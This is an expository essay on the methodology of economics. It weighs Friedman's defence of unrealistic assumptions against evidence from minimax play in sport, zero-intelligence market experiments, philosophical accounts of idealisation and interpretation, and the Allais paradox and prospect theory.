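One of Friedman's examples supports Hausman. Friedman predicts that an economist who treats cigarette makers as perfect competitors will correctly forecast how a tax affects the price of cigarettes. The same treatment would have failed during the Second World War, when the government capped prices while costs rose. Perfect competitors would have cut their output, but the cigarette makers increased theirs substantially. Friedman attributes this to each firm's desire to keep its market share and the prestige of its brand, at a time when an excess-profits tax shifted much of the cost onto the government. He adds that economists would doubtless have recognised the problem in advance. But they could have done so only by examining the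 theory's assumptions about what the firms wanted.

Friedman might answer that the rules for applying a model are part of the hypothesis, and that economists learn them from experience of where the model has worked. He also allows that assumptions can provide indirect evidence if they have worked well in related theories. These points concede much of the case for examining assumptions. A mechanic's knowledge of hoses also comes from experience of how cars perform, and the purpose of looking under the bonnet is to judge how the car will perform.

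Picchio, in *When the “Realism of Assumptions” Mattered*, finds a more awkward case in Friedman's later career. The Phillips curve is a statistical relation in which unemployment is lower when inflation is higher, and many economists in the 1960s thought governments could exploit it. Friedman told the American Economic Association that they could not do so for long, because workers would come to expect the inflation and ask for higher wages. He objected that the relation left out people's expectations, even though it had fitted the data. Picchio argues that Friedman's opponents could have used his own methodological rules against him. In the 1970s inflation and unemployment rose together, much as he had warned.

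### What minimax play requires

Friedman did not test his claim about expert billiard players. He thought it plausible because a player who could not reach roughly the same result as the equations would not be an expert. Other economists have since tested similar claims on athletes, using a part of game theory that makes unusually exact predictions.

The theory concerns contests in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Von Neumann proved in 1928 that each player in such a contest has a strategy, called minimax, that secures the best result she can guarantee against any opponent. Often it requires her to choose at random in certain proportions. Walker and Wooders (2001), in *Minimax Play at Wimbledon*, illustrate this with a tennis serve. The server aims left or right while the receiver leans left or right, and the server wins the point with these probabilities:

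| | Receiver leans left | Receiver leans right |
|---|---|---|
| Serve to the left | 58% | 79% |
| Serve to the right | 73% | 49% |

A server who always aims left will soon face a receiver who always leans left, and will win 58% of points. If she instead chooses at random, aiming left 53⅓% of the time, she wins 65% whichever way the receiver leans. The receiver's best plan is to lean left two-thirds of the time. Serves to the left then win 2/3 × 58% + 1/3 × 79% = 65% of points, and serves to the right win 2/3 × 73% + 1/3 × 49% = 65%.

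So minimax play has two observable consequences. A player's success rate must be the same for every action she uses, since otherwise she should use the more successful ones more often. Her choices must also show no pattern over time, because an opponent could exploit one. Researchers can check both without knowing the probabilities in the table, which nobody can observe in a real match.

The server's equal success rates depend on how often the receiver leans each way. If the receiver leaned left only half the time, serves to the left would win 68.5% of points and serves to the right 61%, however often the server chose each side. A researcher who compares the two success rates is therefore checking whether the receiver's choices give the server anything to exploit.

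### Tennis serves and penalty kicks

Walker and Wooders watched videotapes of ten long matches between top players, most of them finals of major tournaments, from Rosewall against Smith in 1974 to Korda against Sampras in 1997. They separated the first serves by server and by the side of the court he served from, which gave 40 data sets with 3,026 serves in total. Servers won 64% of points when they served to the left and 65% when they served to the right. The difference was statistically significant at the 5% level in only one of the 40 data sets, in which Sampras won 61% of his points against Agassi when serving to the left and 85% when serving to the right. Chance alone would produce about two such results.

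The players did less well at being random, because they switched direction too often, as people generally do when they try to produce a random sequence. Still, they came much closer to minimax than the volunteers in a laboratory card game run by Barry O'Neill in the 1980s. When Walker and Wooders applied the same tests to those 50 people, they rejected equal success rates for 10 and random ordering for 15. Chance alone would produce two or three rejections on each test.

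The tennis players' success may partly reflect a lack of data. From one side of the court, Rosewall served left 70 times and right five times, and five serves are too few to estimate a success rate well. Walker and Wooders calculated that if every receiver had leaned left half the time instead of two-thirds of the time, their combined test would have had a 58% chance of detecting it.

Penalty kicks in soccer are a cleaner case. The ball reaches the goal in about 0.3 seconds, so the goalkeeper has to choose a side before he can see where it is going, and the outcome is settled at once. Palacios-Huerta (2003), in *Professionals Play Minimax*, collected 1,417 kicks, mostly from the Spanish, Italian and English leagues. Kickers scored about 95% of the time when the goalkeeper dived the wrong way, 71% when both chose the goalkeeper's right, and 55% when both chose his left. In Palacios-Huerta's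 tests, players' success rates did not differ significantly between their options, and their choices did not depend on what they or their opponents had done before, as minimax predicts. A player's penalties are usually days or weeks apart, which may leave him less tempted to alternate than a tennis player who serves every half-minute.

More recent work on tennis supports the theory less well. *Disequilibrium Play in Tennis* (Anderson, Rosen and colleagues, 2024) uses roughly ten times as many serves for each pair of players as Walker and Wooders did. It also includes serves aimed at the receiver's body, and lets a player's chances depend on the score and on where he has just served. Its main innovation is to look at the chance of winning a whole service game, which takes at least four points and a lead of two. This magnifies the effect of small mistakes. A server who raises his chance of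 winning each point from 50% to 55% raises his chance of winning the game from 50% to 62.3%.

Anderson and colleagues estimated their model for 99 combinations of server, receiver and playing surface, and in all 99 they rejected the hypothesis that the server was playing an equilibrium strategy. They calculate that Nadal, who won 71% of his service games against Djokovic, could have won 91.5% by choosing the best serve directions. That figure assumes that Djokovic would not have noticed and adapted, and nobody has tried the recommended strategies on court. But the predicted improvement averages about a quarter across all the combinations, which is too large to dismiss as the kind of trivial deviation that a big enough sample will always detect.

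The players' mistakes seem to lie in their beliefs. Anderson and colleagues found that most servers chose well given what they apparently thought their chances were, but misjudged those chances. Friedman's firms act as if they sought the highest returns and had all the knowledge they needed to succeed. Elite tennis players match those firms better in what they seek than in what they know. Results from other sports are also mixed. Anderson and colleagues cite strong support for minimax in penalty kicks, and strong evidence against optimal play in baseball pitching and some decisions in American football.

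### Whether the skill travels

Professionals who play minimax on the field may have a general ability to randomise. In 2007 Palacios-Huerta and Oscar Volij reported that soccer players also played almost exact minimax in laboratory games. Levitt, List and Reiley (2009), in *What Happens in the Field Stays in the Field*, tried to replicate this result with students, professional bridge players, poker players and American soccer professionals. They used O'Neill's game, in which each player picks one of four cards, and minimax play means choosing one card 40% of the time and each of the others 20%. All the groups except the soccer players also played a simpler game with two cards, where the minimax proportions are two-thirds and one-third.

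Levitt and colleagues recruited 130 poker players at the 2006 World Series of Poker, who should have been ideal subjects because a poker player who bets predictably loses money. They came no closer to minimax than the students did, even when warned that their computer opponent would exploit any departure from correct play. The 32 participants from three American soccer clubs were also far from minimax. In a questionnaire afterwards, none of them said unprompted that the card game reminded him of penalty kicks, and many saw little connection even when asked directly.

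The two sets of soccer results conflict, and differences between the players or the procedures may explain why. Levitt and colleagues think it most likely that their professionals could not apply their skill in an unfamiliar setting. This fits psychologists' findings that people transfer learning poorly between tasks.

Friedman's example of the billiard player supports only a limited conclusion. The equations may describe the player's shots at the billiard table excellently, but an economist who took them to describe the player himself would expect him to do equally well at any problem with the same mathematics. He probably would not, but to know that, the economist has to know that the player learned by practising one game, which is a fact about how he produces his shots.

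### Survival in competition

Friedman gave two reasons for thinking that firms behave as if they maximised returns. The more important, in his view, was that the hypothesis had been applied countless times without being contradicted, although he admitted that this record was extremely hard to document. The other was competition. Firms that happen to act like maximisers will prosper and expand, even if their managers decide by habit or pure chance, while other firms will lose money and eventually close.

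Friedman cites a 1950 paper by the economist Armen Alchian, who had made a similar argument but drew a more modest conclusion. Alchian imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on randomly chosen roads, only one of which has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road it is can predict where the traffic will be after a few hours, though no traveller planned anything. Similarly, economists may be able to predict which kinds of firm will survive without assuming that anybody maximises. But just as a traveller needs only enough petrol to keep going, a firm needs only positive profits to survive, and these may be well below the highest it could earn.

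Simon (1978) generalises this objection in *Rationality as Process and as Product of Thought*. Selection may bring a population to the best alternative near its starting point, even when much better ones lie further away. If the environment keeps changing, the population may never be near any optimum. Societies have fed themselves by hunting, by farming and by raiding their neighbours. The survival of each method shows that it worked well enough to keep people alive, but not whether another would have worked better.

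Selection also does not act on everyone to whom economists apply the theory. A firm that persistently wastes a third of its budget will probably fail, whereas a household that does so will be poorer than it need be but will not be replaced by a more consistent one.

### Markets of random traders

Economists can directly study how competition works by setting up markets in a laboratory, as Vernon Smith began to do in the 1950s. The experimenter privately tells each buyer what a unit of an imaginary good is worth to her, and each seller what it costs him to supply one. They trade by double auction, in which buyers call out bids, sellers call out asks, and anyone may accept an offer at any time.

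Suppose four buyers value the good at £10, £8, £6 and £4, and four sellers have costs of £3, £5, £7 and £9. At any price between £6 and £7, two buyers want to buy and two sellers want to sell, so standard theory predicts two trades at a price in that range. These trades produce gains of (10 + 8) − (3 + 5) = £10, the most that any set of trades could produce. Economists measure the efficiency of a market by the share of these possible gains that the traders obtain.

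In Smith's experiments, prices typically settled near the predicted level after a few rounds, although no participant knew the others' values or costs. Smith (1991), in *Rational Choice*, defends standard theory as a correct first approximation to how motivated people behave in laboratory markets. He considers it incomplete because it does not explain how markets converge and leaves out the effort that decisions take.

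In 1993 Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder tested whether this apparent success for the assumption of rational traders depended on the traders being rational. They replaced the traders with computer programs that made offers at random, which they called zero-intelligence traders because they had no aims, no memory and no ability to learn. The only restriction was a budget constraint, which stopped a program from bidding more than the good was worth to it or asking for less than its cost. Markets of these programs reached efficiencies close to 100%. When Gode and Sunder removed the constraint, so that programs could trade at a loss, the markets did much worse.

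The constraint helps so much because the traders with the most to gain tend to trade first. In our example, the buyer who values the good at £10 bids anything from £0 to £10, while the one who values it at £4 never bids more than £4. High bids therefore come mostly from the buyers who value the good most, and low asks from the sellers with the lowest costs. Mismatched trades often reduce the total gains only slightly. If the £10 buyer trades with the £3 seller and the £8 buyer with the £7 seller, the £6 buyer can still trade with the £5 seller. The three trades produce gains of £7 + £1 + £1 = £9, or 90% of the maximum. Gode and Sunder concluded that a market can produce rational results "not only from individual rationality but also from individual irrationality".

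The result depends on the details of the auction. After every trade, Gode and Sunder's programs all discarded their old offers and drew new ones, which gave programs with poor offers many more chances to trade. *Zero-Intelligence Trading without Resampling* finds that without this feature, the budget constraint is no longer enough for efficiency. Learning slightly reduced efficiency when programs could redraw their offers but sharply increased it when they could not, so intelligence does matter in some markets.

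Models with random traders can nevertheless predict things that standard theory gets wrong. Suppose a government sets a maximum price of £8 in our market. Standard theory predicts a price between £6 and £7, so the limit should make no difference. But Gode and Sunder (2003) report in *Double Auction Dynamics* that such limits do affect prices in laboratory experiments, and that a model with zero-intelligence traders accounts for many, though not all, of the discrepancies. A limit might matter in such a model because it removes all the random offers above £8, some of which would have led to trades. Farmer, Patelli and Zovko (2005), in *The predictive power of zero intelligence in financial markets*, applied the idea outside the laboratory. Their model, in which traders place orders at random, explained 96% of the variation across London-listed stocks in the gap between the best buying and selling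 prices.

### Why a correct market forecast proves little about individuals

Even the law of demand, that people buy less of a good when its price rises, does not need rational buyers. Becker showed this in 1962, and Simon called him a surprising source for such an argument. Suppose shoppers each have 9 to spend on apples and pears and pick a random point on their budget line. When an apple costs 1, they can afford up to 9 apples and buy 4.5 on average. When it costs 2, they can afford up to 4.5 and buy 2.25 on average. Demand halves because they can no longer afford the larger quantities. The law therefore predicts the behaviour of a crowd of random shoppers more reliably than that of a single consistent shopper, who might buy more bread when its price rises.

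An observation supports one hypothesis over another only if it is more likely under that hypothesis. If markets of careful traders and markets of random ones both reach nearly full efficiency, then an efficient market is hardly any evidence that its traders are careful. Bronars's random shoppers exposed the same weakness in the tests of consistent spending. Friedman knew that any finite body of evidence fits infinitely many hypotheses, and proposed choosing among them by their simplicity and by how much they predict. Few hypotheses are simpler than random bidding. The hypothesis that traders are rational predicts more, but the additional predictions are about what individuals do, so a market price cannot confirm them.

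Friedman's "as if" argument does not fit individual zero-intelligence traders. A buyer who values the good at £10 may bid £9.50 when a seller would have taken £6.50. She is not behaving as if she maximised anything, even though the market around her yields almost the same total gains as a market of maximisers. An economist can use either model to forecast that total, but forecasting her next bid, or what she would do if no rule stopped her from trading at a loss, requires studying how she chooses.

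## Approximation, norm and interpretation: uses of a theory that is not literally true

Few economists would claim that rational-agent theory is literally true of a trader choosing her next bid. Many keep it as a useful idealisation, but they can mean different things by that. A forecaster may mean that the theory is close enough to the truth for her purposes. An adviser may mean that it sets a standard people should try to meet. A philosopher may mean that we could not make sense of people without assuming they are roughly rational. Some economists deny that the theory is about individual people. An observation that refutes one of these claims may be irrelevant to another.

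### Three readings of a false assumption

The philosopher Alan Musgrave thought that Friedman had defended false assumptions without asking what economists use them to assert. Musgrave (1981), in *‘Unreal Assumptions’ in Economic Theory*, distinguishes three possibilities:

- A negligibility assumption means that some factor has too little effect on the outcome to matter. An economist who predicts the total gains in a double auction by assuming that every trader maximises her profit may mean only that the traders' mistakes barely reduce the total. Gode and Sunder's random traders suggest that this is often true.
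- A domain assumption states where the theory applies. An economist who leaves fairness out of a model may mean that it is only for markets in which fairness makes no difference.
- A heuristic assumption simplifies the development of the theory. A textbook author may assume that consumers know every price, and drop the assumption three chapters later.

An assumption can be false while the claim behind it, that the omitted factor has a negligible effect, is true. Mäki, in *The truth of false idealizations in modeling*, gives the example of a model of a closed economy, one without foreign trade, which hardly any country has. An economist who is forecasting inflation may still be right that foreign trade has a negligible effect on it, and she is more likely to be right about the United States than about Finland. Whether the effect is negligible also depends on how accurate her forecast has to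 be.

Showing that an assumption simplifies the mathematics does much less to justify a model than showing that what it leaves out, such as trade, has a negligible effect. Simplicity depends only on the economist's problem, while the size of the effect depends partly on the economy. Mäki points out that an assumption might equally be necessary for getting a paper into a certain journal, and this would give no reason to believe the paper.

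Musgrave suspected that economists under criticism slide from the strongest of these claims to the weakest without anybody noticing. For example, an economist might assume that people care only about their own money, and at first say that other motives are too weak to matter. After seeing the rejected offers in the ultimatum game, she says that her theory is for markets. When a critic points to labour markets, which Mäki considers an obvious case where models without fairness do not apply, she answers that self-interest is a good starting point. Each answer is reasonable on its own, but if she still gives advice about wages from her original model, she is relying on a claim that she has given up.

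### What a convenient assumption can cost

Hindriks (2005), in *Unobservability, tractability and the battle of assumptions*, traces the use of one convenient assumption over forty years of economics. In 1957 Robert Solow set out to measure productivity growth, the growth in output left after allowing for growth in labour and capital. He needed to weight each input by its share of costs. Those shares depend on marginal cost, the cost of making one more unit, which nobody can observe directly. So Solow assumed perfect competition, under which a profit-maximising firm's marginal cost equals its price, which is easy to observe. Hindriks argues that Solow did not believe the assumption and adopted it because he could not do the calculation without it.

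Suppose wages take 60% of an industry's revenue, but firms charge 25% more than marginal cost. Labour's correct weight is then 1.25 × 60% = 75%. In a boom, firms use 4% more labour and the same amount of capital, and output rises by 3%. With the correct weight, productivity growth is 3 − 0.75 × 4 = 0%. With Solow's weight, it is 3 − 0.6 × 4 = 0.6%, all of which comes from the false assumption.

Economists had noticed that productivity, measured in Solow's way, rose in booms and fell in recessions. In the 1980s Robert Hall dropped the assumption of perfect competition and attributed at least part of this pattern to firms charging more than marginal cost. In 1995 Werner Roeger examined why two versions of Solow's measure disagreed although they were equivalent in theory. Allowing for the same mark-up explained more than 90% of the difference. Both men kept Solow's other main assumption, that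 doubling all inputs doubles output, although Hall did not believe it either.

### Removing an idealisation or leaving it in

Solow's assumption is an example of what the philosopher Ernan McMullin in 1985 called Galilean idealisation. A scientist simplifies a problem to solve it, as Galileo did by ignoring air resistance. According to *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality*, McMullin accepted such simplifications provided that scientists could, at least in principle, replace them as their science progressed. Rational-agent theorists do this when they first assume that decisions take no time or effort and later account for the time the agent spends comparing options.

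Michael Weisberg, in *Three Kinds of Idealization* (2007), contrasts this with minimalist idealisation, in which a scientist includes only the main causes of a phenomenon and does not plan to add the rest. George Akerlof's 1970 model of the used-car market is an example. Suppose half the cars are good and half bad. Owners value a good car at £8,000 and a bad one at £2,000, while buyers would pay £9,000 and £3,000 if they could tell which was which. They can't, so they offer at most the average, £6,000. Owners of good cars refuse, and only bad cars are sold, even though every good car is worth more to a buyer than to its owner.

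No real market has exactly two kinds of car, but adding more kinds would tell us little more about why good cars disappear. Other assumptions matter a great deal, such as the assumption that buyers have roughly correct beliefs. If buyers wrongly believed that 90% of the cars were good, they would offer up to 0.9 × £9,000 + 0.1 × £3,000 = £8,400, and the good cars would sell. An economist therefore cannot treat this assumption as a harmless simplification.

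In *Idealization*, Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) add the practice of keeping several models of the same thing, and argue that each kind of idealisation has its own justification. Mäki objects to part of Weisberg's scheme because the main causes depend on the question, and because a scientist who simplifies for convenience may later find that the missing factor is negligible and so have no reason to put it back.

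Economists would struggle to justify rational-agent theory if they could justify an idealisation only by removing it completely, because nobody has the full and accurate theory of human choice that this would require. Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, think that philosophers have made this requirement too strict. Using examples from physics, they argue that scientists can check an idealisation without completely removing it.

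### When nearly rational is not near enough

Herbert Simon answered Friedman in 1963, in the same discussion as Nagel and Samuelson. He proposed a principle he called continuity of approximation, under which a theory's conclusions should be approximately correct if real conditions are close enough to its assumptions. Physicists can use the law of falling bodies for a ball dropped from a roof because air resistance changes its fall only slightly. Simon wanted economists to find out how close their assumptions were to the truth, and how close they needed to be.

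The blog post *What is a Good Approximation?* complains that economists conflate the claim that an assumption is approximately true with the claim that everything that would follow from it, if it were exactly true, is approximately true. The post mentions epsilon equilibrium, in which each player comes within some small amount of her best possible result, as a well-known reason why the second claim does not follow from the first.

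Suppose two people play a game for 100 rounds. In each round, both choose at the same moment whether to cooperate or defect, and each is paid as follows:

| | The other cooperates | The other defects |
|---|---|---|
| She cooperates | £3 | £0 |
| She defects | £4 | £1 |

Standard theory predicts that players who are perfectly rational, and know this about each other, will defect every time and end up with £100 each. In the last round, defecting pays £1 more whatever the other player does. Since both will defect then, neither has a reason to cooperate in round 99, or in round 98, and so on back to the start.

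Now suppose that each player is content with any plan that earns within £1 of the most she could get. Both plan to cooperate until the other defects, and to defect from then on. They cooperate throughout and earn £300 each. Against the other's plan, either could earn at most £301 (99 × £3 + £4), by defecting only in the last round. Each player is within a third of one per cent of maximising, yet earns three times what the theory predicts for perfect maximisers. Nearly rational players might also defect throughout, so the theory no longer gives a definite forecast. A longer game makes the problem worse, because the £1 becomes a smaller share of the total while the gap between the two outcomes grows.

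Simon's principle thus holds for some predictions and fails for others. The Dutch adults' scores on Afriat's index measure how close they came to consistency, but not how accurate a forecast that assumed perfect consistency would be.

### Newton's laws or Boole's algebra

Herrnstein ended his 1990 article by replacing the comparison between the theory and Newton's laws with a different one. The Newtonian comparison treats people's errors as a kind of friction. A physicist can measure the air resistance on a feather separately, or pump out the air and watch the feather fall as fast as a stone. If choice works the same way, as defenders who use the comparison are committed to saying, people should come closer to maximising as experimenters make their problems simpler, and psychologists should be able to identify the causes of the remaining errors independently.

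Herrnstein doubted this, because his experiments had convinced him that people and pigeons follow a different rule. Advocates of the theory told him that his problems were too complicated to reveal the basic tendency to maximise. He replied that few decisions in ordinary life are simpler, so the tendency must be fragile. They could answer that friction also dominates much of ordinary life, where a box stops soon after we stop pushing it, and that this is no objection to Newton's laws. But engineers can predict roughly where the box will stop. The theory's defenders need a similar account of error that predicts roughly how far people will depart from maximising, rather than just the observation that people make mistakes.

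Herrnstein preferred to compare rational-agent theory with Boolean algebra. The mathematician George Boole published his system of logic in 1854 as *An Investigation of the Laws of Thought*. In its modern form, a true statement has the value 1 and a false one the value 0. The value of "A and B" is A's value multiplied by B's, so it is true only if both parts are. Boole meant to describe how people reason. According to Herrnstein, he failed to do that but invented the algebra that all modern digital computers use. We find computers helpful partly because we often don't think in a Boolean way, and Herrnstein thinks we need rational-agent theory for the same reason. He admits that nobody has properly worked out how people who are not natural maximisers could follow the theory's guidance.

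On this view, people's errors do not count against the theory, but its defenders still have to argue that it is the right standard. Savage broke the independence axiom himself when the economist Maurice Allais put a pair of choices to him in 1952. After thinking it over, he decided he had made a mistake. If someone else thinks just as carefully and stands by the same choices, that gives us some reason to doubt the axiom as a standard, though their first reaction alone would not.

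### Laws and tools

Even a correct standard may be useless as a set of instructions. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and AI, illustrates this with a maze in *Toolbox-thinking and Law-thinking*. Any maze with a way through has a shortest route, but a walker without a map doesn't know which route that is. If the walls connect the entrance to the exit, she can be sure of getting out by keeping her left hand on the wall. If the maze's owner truthfully tells her that the next right turn is on the shortest route, she may still be wise to ignore him, because leaving her wall just once could set her circling a separate group of walls forever.

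Yudkowsky calls the left-hand rule for mazes a tool, which suits some mazes and some walkers. He calls the existence of a shortest route a law, which holds whether or not anyone can use it. The law does not imply that the shortest route is best, since a walker in a wheelchair may prefer a longer route without stairs. He counts expected utility theory as a law, along with the theorem that no heat engine can be more efficient than Carnot's ideal engine. Nobody can build that engine, but engineers can use it to see where their own engines waste heat. Similarly, he holds that anyone whose choices are incoherent in certain ways is following a strategy that some other strategy beats. This is a fact about strategies, and it becomes advice only for someone who wants to avoid the loss and is able to.

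Yudkowsky's essay responds to an exchange with the writer David Chapman, who regards rationality as a bag of tricks and wonders whether a standard that nobody can meet, even in principle, is a good thing. Yudkowsky answers that someone walking through a maze who thinks about the shortest route knows she could do better than the left-hand rule, and may be inspired to write an app that maps the maze.

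The answer is convincing for mazes, because we can measure a route in metres without knowing anything about the walker. It is less convincing for someone who prefers B to A, C to B, and A to C. No utility function represents her preferences, so we can't measure how far she is from her best option. The money pump shows that she can lose a dollar, but it doesn't show which of the three preferences she should give up.

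### Whether understanding people requires rationality

Some philosophers think that nobody can describe a person's beliefs and desires without assuming some rationality. Donald Davidson imagined an interpreter who meets a speaker of an unknown language. She needs to know what he believes to work out what his words mean, and vice versa. She can get started only by assuming that he is mostly consistent and mostly right about his surroundings, an assumption philosophers call the principle of charity. She can then guess that a sentence he utters whenever it rains is about rain, whereas if he might be wrong about nearly everything, the sentence could mean anything.

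Davidson took a similar view of preference, comparing it to length. If our measurements implied that one rod was longer than a second, the second longer than a third, and the third longer than the first, we would conclude that the measurements were wrong, because a quantity that behaved like that would not be length. Likewise, if all of someone's choices formed cycles like this, we would have no grounds for saying that she preferred anything.

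Daniel Dennett reached a related conclusion by thinking about prediction. It is much easier to predict a chess computer's next move by treating it as a player that knows the rules and wants to win, and looking for the best move, than by studying its circuits or its program. Dennett called the first approach the intentional stance. He held that anything whose behaviour we can reliably predict this way, across a wide range of situations, really has beliefs and desires.

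Stephen Stich objected in the 1980s that we readily ascribe beliefs to people who reason badly. In a much-discussed example, a boy sells lemonade at 12 cents a glass, takes a quarter and hands back 11 cents. We still say he believes he owes the customer change, though he has miscalculated it. Psychologists who study fallacies also attribute beliefs to their subjects while showing that those beliefs conflict. Stich suggested that we understand other people by their resemblance to ourselves, not to an ideal reasoner. We can follow a mistake we might have made, and we fail to understand only people whose thinking is very unlike our own. If so, people could be thoroughly irrational and still have beliefs.

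Dennett replied that such cases become puzzling as soon as we try to be exact. There may be no good answer to whether the boy believes that 25 − 12 is 11, that a quarter is worth 23 cents, or that he is handing over 13 cents. This shows only that errors can make it unclear what someone believes. But a woman who violates the independence axiom in a few gambles is still easy to understand. The argument from interpretation therefore supports at most rough consistency, which is much less than expected utility theory requires.

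Even those who agree to look for rationality in people may disagree about where to find it. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz describes a diner who slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. She then notices Lanzhou noodles on the menu, which she likes less than Xi'an noodles, and switches from the eggplant to the Xi'an noodles. Noticing a dish she was never going to order seems to have reversed her preference between the other two.

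Andrew Howes and colleagues explained such reversals in 2016 by supposing that people have fixed utilities but only unreliable access to them. When the diner sees that the Xi'an noodles are clearly better than another dish, she gets some evidence that they are good. On this account, her preferences are consistent and she is using the evidence sensibly. Aronowitz compares this with a model she adapts from Thomas Icard's work. It uses the same mathematics but treats the diner's preferences as her dispositions to come up with one ranking or another when she consults herself, and these dispositions change with the menu. Both models predict the same orders in every restaurant, so no one can tell from her orders whether her preferences are consistent.

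### Agents that are not people

In *The Economic Agent*, Ross rejects the assumption that the agent in economic theory is a model of a human being. He says economic agents are theoretical constructions, so we can't shake hands with them as we can with people. He compares them to income, which nobody objects to economists theorising about even though only salaries appear on payslips. A person's salary is what her employer pays her, while her income, in the technical sense he cites, is the most she could have spent in a year and still ended it as wealthy as she began.

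In 1871 the economist William Stanley Jevons treated the agent as the side of a human being concerned with "lower" material wants. By the 1940s Samuelson and others had removed feelings from the theory. An agent is then anything to which an economist can ascribe a consistent set of preferences. If its preferences change, it counts as a different agent, which is one of Ross's reasons for not identifying agents with people.

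Applied economists most often treat firms and households as agents, and in international economics they often treat countries as agents too. A large firm may respond to changes in supply and demand in the way that maximises its profits, even though nobody in it has worked out the strategy. Ross calls even starfish "perfectly respectable agents", because they pursue prey and flee predators effectively without a brain. He concludes that experiments on human inconsistency belong to psychology and give economists no reason to overhaul their basic theory.

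This does not make the theory true of groups, because a group can be inconsistent even when all its members are consistent. Suppose that a family of three votes on where to go on holiday:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mother | Cardiff | Bangkok | Amsterdam |
| Father | Bangkok | Amsterdam | Cardiff |
| Daughter | Amsterdam | Cardiff | Bangkok |

In a family of three, two members prefer Cardiff to Bangkok, two prefer Bangkok to Amsterdam, and two prefer Amsterdam to Cardiff. If the family decides by majority, it has no consistent ranking and so isn't an agent. Ross reports that economists typically respond to such failures by breaking the household into smaller agents. This can be a real discovery, since husbands and wives often want different things. But an economist who splits an agent after every inconsistency, and divides a single person into several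 when necessary, will never find an agent that violates the theory.

Ross also concedes that economists can't separate agents from people when they judge policies. Most people care mainly about how particular people fare. An economist who recommends a policy because it satisfies preferences efficiently needs those preferences to belong to people, at least in idealised form. The experiments on human inconsistency therefore matter to her after all.

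### What would count against each use

DesRoches and Wells, in *Pluralism about rationality in economics*, argue that failed predictions show only that rational-agent theory is the wrong tool for some questions. They write that we shouldn't judge a paintbrush a failure because it is bad at hammering nails. This is fair to economists who have said which questions they are using the theory to answer, but we still need to know what would show that it answers those questions badly.

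Suppose that many employees intend to start saving next year, and put it off again when next year comes. An economist who forecasts total savings can ignore this as long as her forecasts are as accurate as she promised. If the forecasts are too high year after year, the procrastination is not negligible. She might then restrict the theory to professional investors, but evidence that they also procrastinate would count against the restricted theory. If she calls the theory a first step, it counts against her claim if nobody can improve the theory without starting again from different assumptions. If she offers it as a minimal model of why people save, her explanation fails if it depends on a detail that she had considered unimportant.

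A financial adviser who uses the theory as a standard expects her clients to procrastinate. But if clients who tried to follow her calculations ended up worse off, by their own judgement, than those who simply saved a tenth of their pay, that would count against the theory as practical advice. The standard itself would be in doubt if careful people kept rejecting an axiom after understanding the arguments for it.

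The procrastinators are not a problem for Davidson and Dennett's view, because we understand them very well. The view would be in difficulty if psychologists found a way to identify people's beliefs without assuming consistency, perhaps from brain activity, and then discovered that those beliefs were mostly inconsistent.

Ross thinks individual procrastination matters only if it makes the behaviour of larger units, such as households or markets, inconsistent too. But he also claims that economists' models of these larger units work better with abstract agents than with agents based on human psychology. Economists can test this claim by building both kinds of model and comparing their forecasts of total savings.

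## How well the theory predicts individual choices

Researchers who test expected utility theory on individual choices mostly use gambles, because they can state every prize and probability exactly. This makes it hard to blame a wrong prediction on unrecorded circumstances. The most famous test is Allais's pair of choices between gambles, in which Savage himself first chose in a way that violated the theory.

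### The Allais choices

Allais offered people two choices between lotteries. With his French francs changed to pounds, they are:

| | Lottery | Chance of £5 million | Chance of £1 million | Chance of nothing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| | B | 10% | 89% | 1% |
| Second choice | C | 0% | 11% | 89% |
| | D | 10% | 0% | 90% |

Many people choose A and D. A would make them rich for certain, and they don't want to risk ending up with nothing. In the second choice they will probably win nothing anyway, so they accept a slightly lower chance of winning in return for a prize five times as large.

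No utility function can produce this pair of answers. The zero and unit of utility are free, so we can give nothing a utility of 0 and £1 million a utility of 1, and write x for the utility of £5 million. Then:

- Choosing A over B requires 1 > 0.10x + 0.89, so x must be less than 1.1.
- Choosing D over C requires 0.10x > 0.11, so x must be more than 1.1.

The answers conflict with the independence axiom. We can think of A as an 11% chance of £1 million plus an 89% chance of £1 million. B also contains that 89% chance of £1 million. If we replace it with an 89% chance of nothing in both lotteries, A becomes C and B becomes D. The axiom implies that changing a part that both lotteries share can't affect which one a person prefers, so anyone who chooses A over B should also choose C over D.

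### Prospect theory

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the best-known alternative, prospect theory, in 1979. They kept the idea of a weighted sum but changed what goes into it:

V = w(p₁)·v(x₁) + w(p₂)·v(x₂) + … + w(pₙ)·v(xₙ)

Here each x is a gain or loss from a reference point, which is usually what the person has now. Suppose someone receives £1,000 and then chooses between another £500 for certain and a coin toss to win another £1,000 or nothing. Someone else receives £2,000 and then chooses between losing £500 for certain and a coin toss to lose £1,000 or nothing. Both are choosing between £1,500 for certain and an even chance of £1,000 or £2,000. When Kahneman and Tversky gave people choices like these, most in the first position took the sure amount, and most in the second gambled.

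The function v gives the value of each gain or loss. It falls more steeply for losses than it rises for gains, which is called loss aversion. If a loss counts twice as much as an equal gain, a coin toss to win £150 or lose £100 has a value of 0.5 × 150 − 0.5 × 2 × 100 = −25, so the person turns it down even though she would gain £25 on average.

The function w replaces each probability with a decision weight, which is typically too high for small probabilities and too low for large ones. One common formula is

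w(p) = δp^γ / (δp^γ + (1 − p)^γ)

Fudenberg, Kleinberg and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring the Completeness of Economic Models*, fitted this formula to the answers of students in Zurich and obtained δ = 0.9 and γ = 0.5. These values give probabilities of 10%, 11% and 89% weights of about 0.23, 0.24 and 0.72. To repeat the Allais calculation, let x be the value of £5 million. Choosing A over B requires 1 > 0.23x + 0.72, so x must be less than about 1.22. Choosing D over C requires 0.23x > 0.24, so x must be more than about 1.04. Anyone whose x lies between these limits will choose A and D, so the weights allow this pattern but do not guarantee it. The students' value function, which was estimated from much smaller sums, would put x well above this range.

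The simple formula can also assign a higher value to a plainly worse gamble. It gives a 5% probability a weight of 0.17 and a 10% probability a weight of 0.23. Two 5% chances therefore have a combined weight of 0.34, so a 5% chance of £100 plus a 5% chance of £99 would be worth more than a 10% chance of £100. In 1992 Tversky and Kahneman removed this problem in cumulative prospect theory, where the weight of a prize also depends on its rank among the others.

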